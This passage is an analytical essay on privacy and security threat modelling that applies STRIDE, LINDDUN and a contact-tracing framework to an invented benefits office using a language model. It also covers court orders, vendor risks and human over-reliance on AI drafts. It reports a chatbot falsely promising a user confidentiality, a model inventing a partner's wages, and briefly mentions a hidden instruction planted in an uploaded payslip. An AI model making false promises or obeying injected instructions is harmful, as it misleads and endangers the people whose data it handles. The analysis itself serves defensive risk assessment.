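Norway's contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, recorded Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations and sent them to a central database. It had almost 600,000 active users in early June 2020 (Healthcare IT News, *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned*). On 12 June, the data protection authority gave notice of a temporary ban because infections had fallen and it no longer considered the intrusion proportionate (EDPB, *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*, 2020). The public health institute stopped the app and agreed to delete the data, but its director warned that this would weaken the country's control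 over the virus (Norwegian Institute of Public Health, *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp*).

Proportionality is one of TPTM's eight principles, but none of its 14 threats describes an app that loses its justification as circumstances change, or a regulator that shuts it down. Gangavarapu and colleagues published three months after Norway stopped the app, so they could have included both. LINDDUN's non-compliance category covers the breach of law but doesn't identify a falling infection rate as a possible cause. An analyst using STRIDE might have noted the loss of service but would have had no reason to consider the regulator.

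Pennsylvania hired a company called Insight Global to provide staff for contact tracing. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company failed to protect people's health information, citing unencrypted emails and unsecured Google files (PhillyVoice, *Firm that performed COVID contact tracing for Pa. to pay $2.7 million*, 2024). In April 2021, the company said it had secured every link. Reporters then found personal information still online, and the company, which apparently didn't know where all the copies were, asked former employees to help close the remaining links (Martines, *Fired Pa. contractor seeks to secure contact tracing data*, 2021).

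All three frameworks have a category for leaks like this one, but none includes the path it took. The data leaked through files that employees had shared for their own convenience, which no official diagram would show. TPTM's examples of processors are cloud, database and app providers, so it is easy to overlook a company that supplies staff.

| Event | STRIDE | LINDDUN | TPTM |
|---|---|---|---|
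| Singapore's police request | Neither | Threat | Threat and path |
| German police and Luca | Threat, if the access was unlawful | Threat | Threat |
| Code injection in Luca | Threat | Neither | Neither |
| Android's system log | Threat | Threat | Threat and part of the path |
| Norway's halted app | Loss of service only | Threat | Principle only |
| Pennsylvania contractor | Threat | Threat | Threat |

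Six events are too few to rank the frameworks, and another analyst might fill in some of the cells differently. TPTM did best where it described a particular person using a particular power, as in Singapore, but was no better than LINDDUN where it relied on broad categories. None of the six events involved the faked or relayed Bluetooth signals that make up much of TPTM's list.

### The 14 threats in the benefits office

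Each of TPTM's threats can be tested separately on the invented benefits office. A threat carries over if the same attacker could do much the same thing there. It carries over with changes if the harm is similar but happens in a different way.

| TPTM threat | In the invented benefits office | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forces a user to show their infection status in the app | A landlord makes a tenant log in to the portal and show the benefit decision | Carries over |
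| The app makes it hard to withdraw consent | The office doesn't rely on consent, but a claimant can't find out how to object to the use of a model | Carries over changed |
| Authorities use a subpoena to get data from the user | The police or a court demand prompts and drafts from the office or the vendor | Carries over changed |
| Users know too little about the app, and someone misleads them into uploading private data | A claimant uploads a full medical history because the portal doesn't explain what the office needs | Carries over |
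| A user loses control of the phone | A former partner picks up a phone that is still logged in to the portal | Carries over |
| Third-party tools leak data | The document reader sends a crash report with a payslip attached | Carries over |
| Authorities store data indefinitely and later link them with other data | The vendor trains a model on old prompts, and deleting the log doesn't remove what the model has learned | Carries over changed |
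| Operators identify users from IP addresses and similar data | The vendor recognises a tenant from the facts in a prompt, although the office removed the name | Carries over changed |
| Attackers collect Bluetooth codes and build profiles of people's movements | The portal doesn't broadcast anything | Does not |
| Attackers follow a phone by its Bluetooth address | The portal doesn't use Bluetooth | Does not |
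| Range extenders make distant phones seem close | The office doesn't measure distance | Does not |
| An attacker relays signals from a testing centre to cause false alarms | A claimant uploads a lower-paid colleague's genuine payslip | Carries over changed |
| An attacker copies genuine codes to many distant places | Several people use the same genuine tenancy agreement for different claims | Carries over changed |
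| An attacker uses one person's verification code in another app | The portal accepts a login code issued for one claim when someone uploads documents to another | Carries over |

Five of the threats carry over to AI, six carry over with changes and three do not. That is more than one might expect from a list written for Bluetooth contact tracing, but the count partly depends on a generous reading. For example, a relayed radio signal and a borrowed payslip are alike only in that genuine data appear where they don't belong, and a team would probably think of the payslip without TPTM.

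The coercion threats are more useful to the office, because neither the STRIDE nor the LINDDUN table directly covers a person who is forced to reveal something. A team can turn them into an extra question for every data store: who could demand these data, from whom, and what would that person do? At the invented office, the police might phone a caseworker who wants to help and hasn't been told who is allowed to answer. In the Luca case, the app's developers turned the police away, but the health office could produce the same data and did. So the invented office and its vendor both need to know how they would respond to such a demand, especially since courts have already ordered AI companies to keep or hand over chatbot logs.

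### What contact tracing doesn't prepare an analyst for

The table maps threats from TPTM to the office, but not the reverse. Several of the most serious threats at the invented office have no counterpart among the 14. They include the hidden instruction in the payslip, the partner the model made up, and the caseworker who approves a wrong draft.

One reason is that an exposure-notification phone accepts very little from strangers. It receives short codes in a fixed format and compares them with a list. An attacker can make a code appear in the wrong place, but the code can't contain an instruction for the phone, whereas a payslip uploaded to the invented office can contain one for the model. Luca's injection flaw is the exception among the contact-tracing events, and TPTM's scope excluded that kind of attack.

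The outputs also differ. An exposure app produces a warning, which the recipient can check with a test. Gangavarapu and colleagues took false warnings seriously because enough of them could alarm the public and overwhelm manual contact tracers. But the app applies a fixed rule, so the same codes and keys produce the same result. Liao and colleagues trace many of the new privacy threats from generative AI to its unpredictability. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and it can get the context wrong and give one person's data to another. Its mistakes are also as fluent as the rest of its output. TPTM's closest goal is misattribution, or attributing one person's data to someone else, which doesn't cover the invented partner's wages of 1,400 a month because they don't belong to anyone.

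A model's behaviour can also change after the office has finished its analysis. Contact-tracing apps could change too, because Google could update its part of the system on people's phones without any action by a health authority. It removed the exposure data from the log this way. But an update like that has a narrow purpose, and an engineer can read the changed line. If the invented office's vendor replaces its model with a newer one, every draft letter may change in ways nobody chose, while the diagram stays the same. TPTM sensibly recommends repeating the analysis at various stages of development and deployment, but the office can repeat it at the right time only if the vendor announces the change.

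Finally, an AI deployment has more parties, and some of them never agreed to take part. TPTM assigns everyone to one of three legal roles and defines data subjects as the "users or business entities" of the system. That was reasonable for exposure notification, where a phone had to run the software before it could broadcast a code. At the invented office, the claimant's real partner, whose payslip is in the index, isn't a user or a business. The landlord named in the tenancy agreement may not have an account either. The caseworker uses the system every day but fits none of the three roles.

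## Adding the people who run, use and are affected by the system

The caseworker in the invented benefits office has the last chance to stop a wrong letter, but the diagram shows her as an external entity. The analyst therefore considers only two STRIDE questions about her, on spoofing and repudiation, and three LINDDUN questions, on her own data. None of the five covers whether she would approve a wrong draft.

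If the analyst redraws the caseworker as a process, she gets all six STRIDE questions, and the total for the drawing rises from 80 to 84. The four new questions are worth asking, because someone might mislead her, overload her, or talk her into revealing a tenant's income (information disclosure) or approving something beyond her authority (elevation of privilege). *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, also draws the people who oversee an AI system as a process, to show their active role. In LINDDUN, the change adds four privacy questions about the caseworker but removes the one about unawareness, which the element table covers only for external entities. That question might reveal that managers time her approvals without telling her.

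All six STRIDE questions are still about what an attacker might do to or through the caseworker. Threats include accidents, so an analyst could classify her tiredness as denial of service. But no category covers an honest, rested and undisturbed caseworker who approves a wrong refusal because the AI's last 40 drafts were right.

### Operators, users and people affected

The caseworker is an operator because she approves the system's outputs on the office's behalf. The claimant is a user of the portal. The claimant's partner neither operates nor uses the system, but the partner's wages are in the document index and affect the decision. An operator can let a mistake through, and a user can be harmed through their own account. Someone who never uses the system may not know there is a decision to object to.

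A person can use one part of a system and only be affected by another. In 2013, Michigan's labour department deployed a model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000 (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). The claimants had applied for benefits, but they hadn't used the fraud model. The analyst should therefore assign roles separately for each part of the system. In the invented office, the claimant uses the portal but is only affected by the language model.

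### What the human-centred extensions add

STRIDE-HF, from 2021, mostly concerns operators. *A human factor approach to threat modeling*, by Ferro, Marrella and Catarci, keeps STRIDE's six threats and links them to the "Dirty Dozen", a 1997 list of causes of error in aircraft maintenance that includes fatigue, stress, distraction, complacency and workplace norms. A table gives examples of behaviour and a response for each threat. Under elevation of privilege, for instance, an employee gives someone access to a file because a person in authority asked for it. The paper attributes this to a lack of assertiveness and suggests making it easier to report superiors.

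An analyst using the method observes or interviews staff to learn which causes are present, then looks up the threats those causes could lead to. The analyst can also start with a threat and work back to its causes. At the invented office, the analyst might find that caseworkers share a password on busy days to save time.

Ferro and colleagues' mapping probably wouldn't reveal the risk that a caseworker approves a draft letter about a made-up partner. They were looking for mistakes that make an attack easier, and this one doesn't let an attacker in. They also left decision-making and attitudes for later work, although over-reliance on a model involves both. The mapping is theoretical. They have used it in a training game, in which players look for lapses such as a note with login details on the floor, but they say the game was not meant to validate it. An analyst can still ask whether each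 of the twelve causes would make a caseworker check less carefully.

The Human HARMS model covers people who use a system against each other. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, designed it for situations such as domestic abuse, in which the abuser often has legitimate access and uses the technology as its makers intended. Its name comes from its five categories, which the table applies to the invented office:

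| Category | What the analyst asks | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Which channels or features could someone use to cause distress? | A former partner keeps reporting false changes, and each report produces a letter demanding proof |
| Access and infiltration | Can someone gain access, share it or extend it? | A partner sets up the account for the household and keeps the only password |
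| Restrictions | Can one person limit or remove another's access? | The partner changes the phone number for login codes, so the tenant can't log in |
| Manipulation and tampering | Can someone control or confuse another person through the system? | The partner edits the claim and insists that the tenant made the mistake |
| Surveillance | Can someone watch another person through the system? | A tenant moves out to escape the partner and updates the claim, and the partner reads the new address |

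Turk and colleagues evaluated HARMS by analysing a smart speaker with both HARMS and STRIDE. With HARMS, they found that someone could make the speaker read abusive messages aloud, or register another adult as a child to restrict what that person can do. With STRIDE, they found that someone could disconnect the mute button inside the device. Both methods revealed ways to eavesdrop. In their comparison of frameworks, harassment is the only HARMS category with no counterpart in STRIDE or LINDDUN.

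The evaluation covered one device and was done by one team, with no count of the threats and no test by outside analysts. HARMS also differs less from STRIDE than the paper suggests. The paper argues that gaslighting, or making people doubt their own memory, fits none of the older frameworks well, but its own STRIDE analysis includes gaslighting under repudiation, because an abuser could hide actions in the logs. In *Human HARMS*, a blog post about the model, Turk, Talas and Hutchings recommend combining several methods, which is sensible for the benefits office too. HARMS would help the office protect claimants from people they know, but would help little with a caseworker's honest mistake.

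STRIDE-HF and HARMS both give the analyst a list written by experts. Other researchers start by asking people what they fear. Usman and Zappala reviewed this approach in *SoK* in 2025. They screened about 9,200 papers from six conferences held between 2018 and 2023 and kept 78, most based on interviews. Only 22 described their work as threat modelling. From these papers, Usman and Zappala built a framework with four components: a person's context, the threats they perceive, what they do to protect themselves, and their reflections on what works and what gets in the way.

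Asking people how they protect themselves can reveal threats that a diagram doesn't show. Suppose tenants tell the example office that they upload every document they own, because a neighbour once lost two months' benefit over a missing page. This fills the index with data that the office doesn't need. A clearer list of required documents would help more than another security control.

However, the review covers only threats that people perceive. A partner who has never heard of the model can't mention it in an interview, and a caseworker who trusts the drafts too much is unlikely to report that as a problem.

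### How often people accept wrong advice

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model more than its abilities warrant, for example by accepting incorrect outputs. Interviews measure it poorly, but experiments can measure it by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong.

In the experiment closest to the benefits office, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance to each of 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestions. The researchers set the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of those each caseworker saw were correct.

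On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw the suggestion were right only 18.5% of the time, compared with 38% for the control group. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, although there were only four of them. Caseworkers' opinions of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

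The chatbot still helped overall, raising average accuracy from 49% to 70%. Gosciak and colleagues think that as chatbots improve, the bigger problem will be caseworkers not using good advice, because even those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. The caseworkers advise applicants but don't decide claims, and more than a third failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because divided attention is normal in such jobs.

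Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and they averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the drop on the flawed ones was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

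The benefits caseworker's job is more like reviewing a draft than answering test questions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

Other results are less worrying. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The study did not measure whether people overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. In the benefits office, for example, someone might not notice that a draft leaves out one of the tenant's children.

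The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A deployer therefore can't take its caseworkers' error rate from a study of physicians or cadets.

### From 120 drafts to 2.4 wrong letters

Suppose the invented office's model writes 120 drafts a day, 4% of them are wrong, and caseworkers catch half of those. The number of wrong letters that go out is

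drafts × share wrong × share of wrong drafts missed = 120 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 2.4 a day.

That makes 600 wrong letters over 250 working days. All three inputs are invented, and the catch rate may be too high. If caseworkers caught only the same share of errors as the physicians who reviewed messages to patients, between 3.2 and 3.6 wrong letters would go out each day.

The formula also assumes that caseworkers never spoil a correct draft. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 115 or so correct drafts, they would add more than one wrong letter a day. Simply telling caseworkers to be more suspicious could therefore add more errors than it removes.

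**The number of drafts.** The office could choose not to use the model for decisions with the worst consequences. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for questions such as eligibility. If caseworkers wrote 30 refusals a day themselves, the model would write 90 drafts, and the number of wrong letters resulting from its drafts would fall to 1.8 a day if the other two rates stayed the same. Caseworkers make mistakes in their own letters too, so the office would have to compare the two error rates to know whether tenants were better off.

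**The share that are wrong.** Calculating the award with ordinary code and testing each new version of the model on old cases would each remove some errors. But the benefit may be smaller than the formula suggests, because people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. If a better model halved the error rate to 2% but the catch rate fell from a half to a quarter, the office would send 1.8 wrong letters a day, rather than the 1.2 it would send if the catch rate stayed the same.

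To raise the share of wrong incomes that caseworkers catch, the first repair is to add the missing arrow that brings them the payslip, because they can't spot a wrong income without it. Adding only the model's reasons would help less. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance, and people defer more when an output is harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing an image of the payslip's wage line next to the figure in the draft would make checking easy.

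Another method that *Trusting the Tool* lists for reducing over-reliance is asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The caseworker could enter the income from the payslip before the draft appears, and the software could then highlight any difference. This takes time, and if two caseworkers share the 120 drafts over a seven-hour day, each has seven minutes per letter.

A warning on doubtful drafts would take less time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. They also saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues, with a wide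 plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the benefits office, a green light could do harm if the checking models and the drafting model misread the same smudged payslip.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, while the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Giving difficult drafts to senior caseworkers would therefore help, but it wouldn't replace the other measures.

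Feedback could matter even more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. An assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, but 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The questions were hard, and people in a preliminary test chose the correct answer from two options only 47% of the time, so experienced caseworkers might be harder to persuade when they know the rules well.

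The office could give caseworkers feedback by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and promptly telling them which they missed, while making sure that no planted draft reaches a tenant. The office may discover real mistakes only on appeal, months later. With planted drafts, caseworkers would also see errors more often, and the office could measure what share they catch. If they caught 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 40% and 60%.

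Asking caseworkers whether they like a system doesn't show whether it improves their work. In a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment office, Magesh and colleagues tested an AI system that drafts questions for claimants and employers. Staff rated it highly, and results with it were better than in historical cases, but a control group without it did equally good work just as quickly.

### Keeping the list finite

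Once an analysis includes people, it is hard to say where it should stop. A caseworker might be ill, a landlord might be vindictive and a tenant might be unable to read the language of the letter. Usman and Zappala describe a vast range of threats to people, with physical, emotional, relational and financial harms that depend on each person's circumstances. A team that returns to the software because it reasonably expects never to finish would miss socio-technical threats. Developers marked down the three AI-aware methods for their weakness on these threats.

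The office can limit the list as STRIDE does, with a fixed set of questions for each type, except that here the types are roles:

| Role | Groups in the invented office | Questions for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Caseworkers, IT administrators | Can they see the evidence that would show an output is wrong? Do they have time to check it? What does it cost them to reject an output? How do they learn about their mistakes? |
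| User | Claimants | Could someone close to them use the system against them? Could the system lead them to disclose too much or give up a right? |
| Person affected | Household members, landlords | What does the system record or decide about them? How would they find out? How could they correct it? |

This adds 16 questions: eight about operators, two about users and six about people affected. The total grows with the number of groups, not the number of people in them. The office can drop any answer that doesn't lead to one of the four harms it named at the start. For example, a caseworker's dislike of the new screen layout doesn't belong on the list unless it makes her miss errors or delays payments.

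Asking how much work it takes to reject an output can reveal a threat that the original tables leave out. Suppose approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a new letter, and managers count only finished letters. Caseworkers then have a reason to approve doubtful drafts even if they don't trust the model. The office could fix this by counting a rejected draft as finished work.

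A fixed list also misses some threats, and nobody has tested whether these questions find more of them than an open discussion would. A few interviews with each group, perhaps arranged through a tenants' association, would let people raise problems that no one at the office had considered. If the office sets the number of interviews in advance, the analysis will still end.

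## Adding vendors, courts and regulators

The invented benefits office can interview its caseworkers and claimants, but some bodies that could affect a claim don't know the office exists. A court in another country could forbid the vendor from deleting a tenant's payslip, or a government could ban the vendor's model. Drawing such a body as an external entity doesn't help much. Drawing the tribunal this way only produced LINDDUN questions about the tribunal's own data.

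### Duty, threat and safeguard

An outside body can impose a duty on the office, be the source of a threat, or act as a safeguard that catches or reverses a failure the office missed.

The tribunal in the invented case plays all three roles. Its rulings oblige the office to explain refusals. A new ruling could make every letter in the queue unlawful and delay payments. The tribunal also protects a tenant whose refusal letter mentions a partner who doesn't exist, as long as the tenant appeals in time. If the analyst lists the tribunal only as a source of duties, people may not notice that omitting the appeal deadline from a letter disables this safeguard.

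Listing a court as the source of a threat doesn't mean the office should resist its orders. The court may be right, and the best preparation is often to hold less data or have a fallback.

The analyst then asks the same questions about every data store and data flow. The table gives the answers for two stores in the invented case. The second, the vendor's own copy of the prompts, is missing from the office's drawing.

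| Question | The office's case file | The vendor's copy of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The office, on another department's servers | The vendor or its cloud company, perhaps abroad |
| Under which law? | The GDPR and national benefits law | The GDPR, the contract and the law of the vendor's home country |
| Who can compel someone to keep it or hand it over? | The tribunal, or police with the right order | A foreign court, perhaps in a case unrelated to the office |
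| Who can halt its use? | The data protection authority | The vendor, the cloud company or a government |
| Who can sell it? | Nobody, though a reorganisation could move it to another public body | The vendor's owners or a bankruptcy court might try |
| Who can change it? | Caseworkers and IT administrators | The vendor, which can also change how long it keeps the prompts |
| Who would be told? | The office | The vendor, and the office only if someone passes the news on |

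The office has three stores and 12 flows, which it can cover in three groups because the answers within each group are much the same. Ten of the 15 stay inside the office, two run between the claimant and the portal, and three go to or from the vendor. Nobody has tested whether these questions reveal more than a conversation with a good lawyer would, and the office should consult one in any case.

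### Inside the vendor's box

"The vendor" can be several companies. A model maker trains the model and releases new versions, and a cloud company runs it. A logging service might store prompts and outputs so engineers can trace faults, and a subcontractor might read the ones a filter flags as suspicious. Sometimes one company does all of this.

The invented office splits the box by adding the model maker and the subcontractor as external entities and the vendor's log as a data store. It also adds three flows: new versions to the model, copies of prompts to the vendor's log, and flagged prompts to the subcontractor. These six elements raise the number of STRIDE questions from 80 to 97 and LINDDUN questions from 126 to 156.

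The split matters because these companies have different powers. The US defence department, now called the Department of War, used a version of Anthropic's language model Claude through other companies' platforms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anyone who wanted those prompts would have had to ask the department or a company that ran one of the platforms.

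A vendor can silently replace the model without changing anything on the office's drawing. The department had a good safeguard. Its deployed models were static, so Anthropic could change one only by supplying a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the department tested before approving. The invented office could ask for a fixed version, notice before the vendor withdraws it, and time to test the next one on old claims.

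The vendor can also change the filters around a model without changing the model itself. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. At the benefits office, a stricter filter could make the model refuse to draft a letter for a tenant who has fled a violent partner, and that tenant would then wait longer than everyone else.

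**Retention terms.** A vendor might promise in its contract to delete prompts within 30 days but not mention the logging service's copy or the backups. The office should ask for the deletion period at each store and for any exceptions. A common exception lets the vendor keep data when the law requires it, and the office has no control over when that happens.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data included the names and email addresses of some customers of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The intruder got no prompts and never entered OpenAI's own systems. A customer whose threat model showed OpenAI as a single box would have had no reason to think about Mixpanel.

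Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for the office must notify the office of a breach "without undue delay". The office then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the breach happens at a subcontractor's subcontractor, the news has to pass through several companies before it reaches the office, so each contract in the chain needs its own deadline for reporting breaches.

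Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose closing the supply-chain gap in the three AI-aware methods they tested by automatically identifying third-party parts from files that list a system's software components. This would help a team find a forgotten code library, but the files would not list the courts that can give the vendor orders or who might buy the vendor next year.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

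The fictional office relies on its vendor to delete prompts within 30 days. In May 2025, a court order forced OpenAI to keep data it had promised users around the world it would delete.

The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over the use of their articles to train its models, and wanted records of what ChatGPT had written. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's later *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the law firm Duane Morris, describes the order as one sign of a growing tension between openness about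 AI systems and data privacy.

The newspapers had a reasonable argument, since they could hardly prove that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles if OpenAI deleted the evidence. But the order also covered people with no connection to the case. It applied to consumer ChatGPT and to the API, except for API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI didn't store. OpenAI explained the order to its users in June 2025, the month after the order, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

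The software developer Simon Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a massive disadvantage, because paying API customers might switch to a company whose data retention terms a court had not overridden. Switching would have helped customers at the time, but a court could later give the new company a similar order.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to preserve data it already held from before that date, unless the data came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts the parties had agreed on.

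The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. OpenAI offered to search 20 million logs for conversations that involved the news organisations, but Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade users' privacy.

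In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop its models repeating protected books and articles. She did not rule on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the case was still going in October 2026, when the court ruled on a disputed study.

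Two LINDDUN types fit the preservation order. One is Data Disclosure, because OpenAI stored conversations for longer than the service needed them. The other is Unawareness and Unintervenability, because a user could press "delete" without the data being erased. An analyst could have asked about both at the store of past chats, but would have seen no sign of a New York court on the data flow diagram. These diagrams have no symbol for how long a store keeps data or who can forbid its deletion, so the store and its arrows looked the same before and after the order. The handover did create a new flow, from OpenAI to the plaintiffs, but only after the court had ordered it.

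If the invented office had been an ordinary API customer in 2025, the vendor could have kept its claimants' payslips for more than four months instead of 30 days. Being in Europe would have helped only at the end. A zero-retention agreement would have prevented this, and so would sending only the wage instead of the whole payslip. The office's record of exclusions also needs another line, because the yearly check for proof of deletion could come 11 months too late. The contract should require the vendor to tell the office promptly, if the court allows, about any order that stops deletion.

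### Chat histories in a bankruptcy

A vendor can change owners as well as retention terms. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. Its owners planned to auction the platform together with its users' conversations.

Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, told the court that month that it had to address data privacy and the protection of minors before any sale. In November, 42 of them asked the court to reject the plan. The planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to a press release summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and given risk scores to users it flagged. Some people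 had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. One of its chatbots went further when consumer groups tested it, posing as a therapist and promising that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this line from the attorneys general's filing. A data flow diagram would not have recorded the promise, because the model made it up during the conversation.

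The argument for a quick sale is that the assets lose value while the court waits, which harms creditors. Jones accepts this but wanted a pause because the models for sale might be built from data the company had no right to collect. A buyer who deleted every chat could still own a model trained on those chats. The only bidder the company had disclosed was formed one day before the company chose it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Users would have little basis for judging how such a new buyer would treat their data.

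Some objectors wanted better terms more than they wanted to stop the sale. Maryland's attorney general urged the court to "change the terms of this auction" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Under US bankruptcy law, a court can approve a sale of personal data that conflicts with the seller's privacy policy after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed.

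The company scheduled the auction for 1 December 2026. The attorneys general can act as a safeguard through objections like these even if a sale goes ahead, for example by persuading the court to exclude minors' chats.

Such a sale again involves Unawareness and Unintervenability, because users who relied on the policy have no part in choosing the buyer. It also fits Data Disclosure, since another company would receive the chats, and Non-compliance, since the seller would depart from its own policy. The diagram doesn't show any of this because its notation doesn't record owners. After a sale, the same program can read the same database on the same server, and every shape and arrow will still be correct.

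The invented office is in a stronger position than Character.AI's users. Under the GDPR, its vendor handles claimants' data on the office's instructions and must return or delete the data when the service ends, so the vendor would have no right to sell it. But the office might have to explain that to a foreign bankruptcy court. The office should find out in advance how it would learn that the vendor was insolvent, and how quickly it could get the data deleted.

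### Losing a model overnight

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The company had refused to let the Department of War use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March.

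The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Many civilian agencies moved much faster, although the dispute was about military and surveillance uses. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access on the first day. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, a threat model would already have listed those dependencies and alternatives.

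In STRIDE terms, this is denial of service. The agencies no longer had permission to use the model, although it still worked and nobody had attacked it. The diagram has no element for permission, and an analyst who asked what could stop the model would probably think instead of a power cut or an attacker flooding it with requests.

The government objected to Anthropic's control over the model. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael described the model as a "black box" and warned that Anthropic could disable it or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Thayer (2026) makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative policy institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a vendor creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system the armed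 forces depend on.

Anthropic answered that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that its two restrictions existed only in the contract. It had also offered to help the department move to another vendor. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and granted a permanent injunction. By then, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor. Her preliminary injunction had already blocked the ban for more than five months, so in this dispute a court was a safeguard for the agencies that wanted to keep using Claude.

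On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a separate law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

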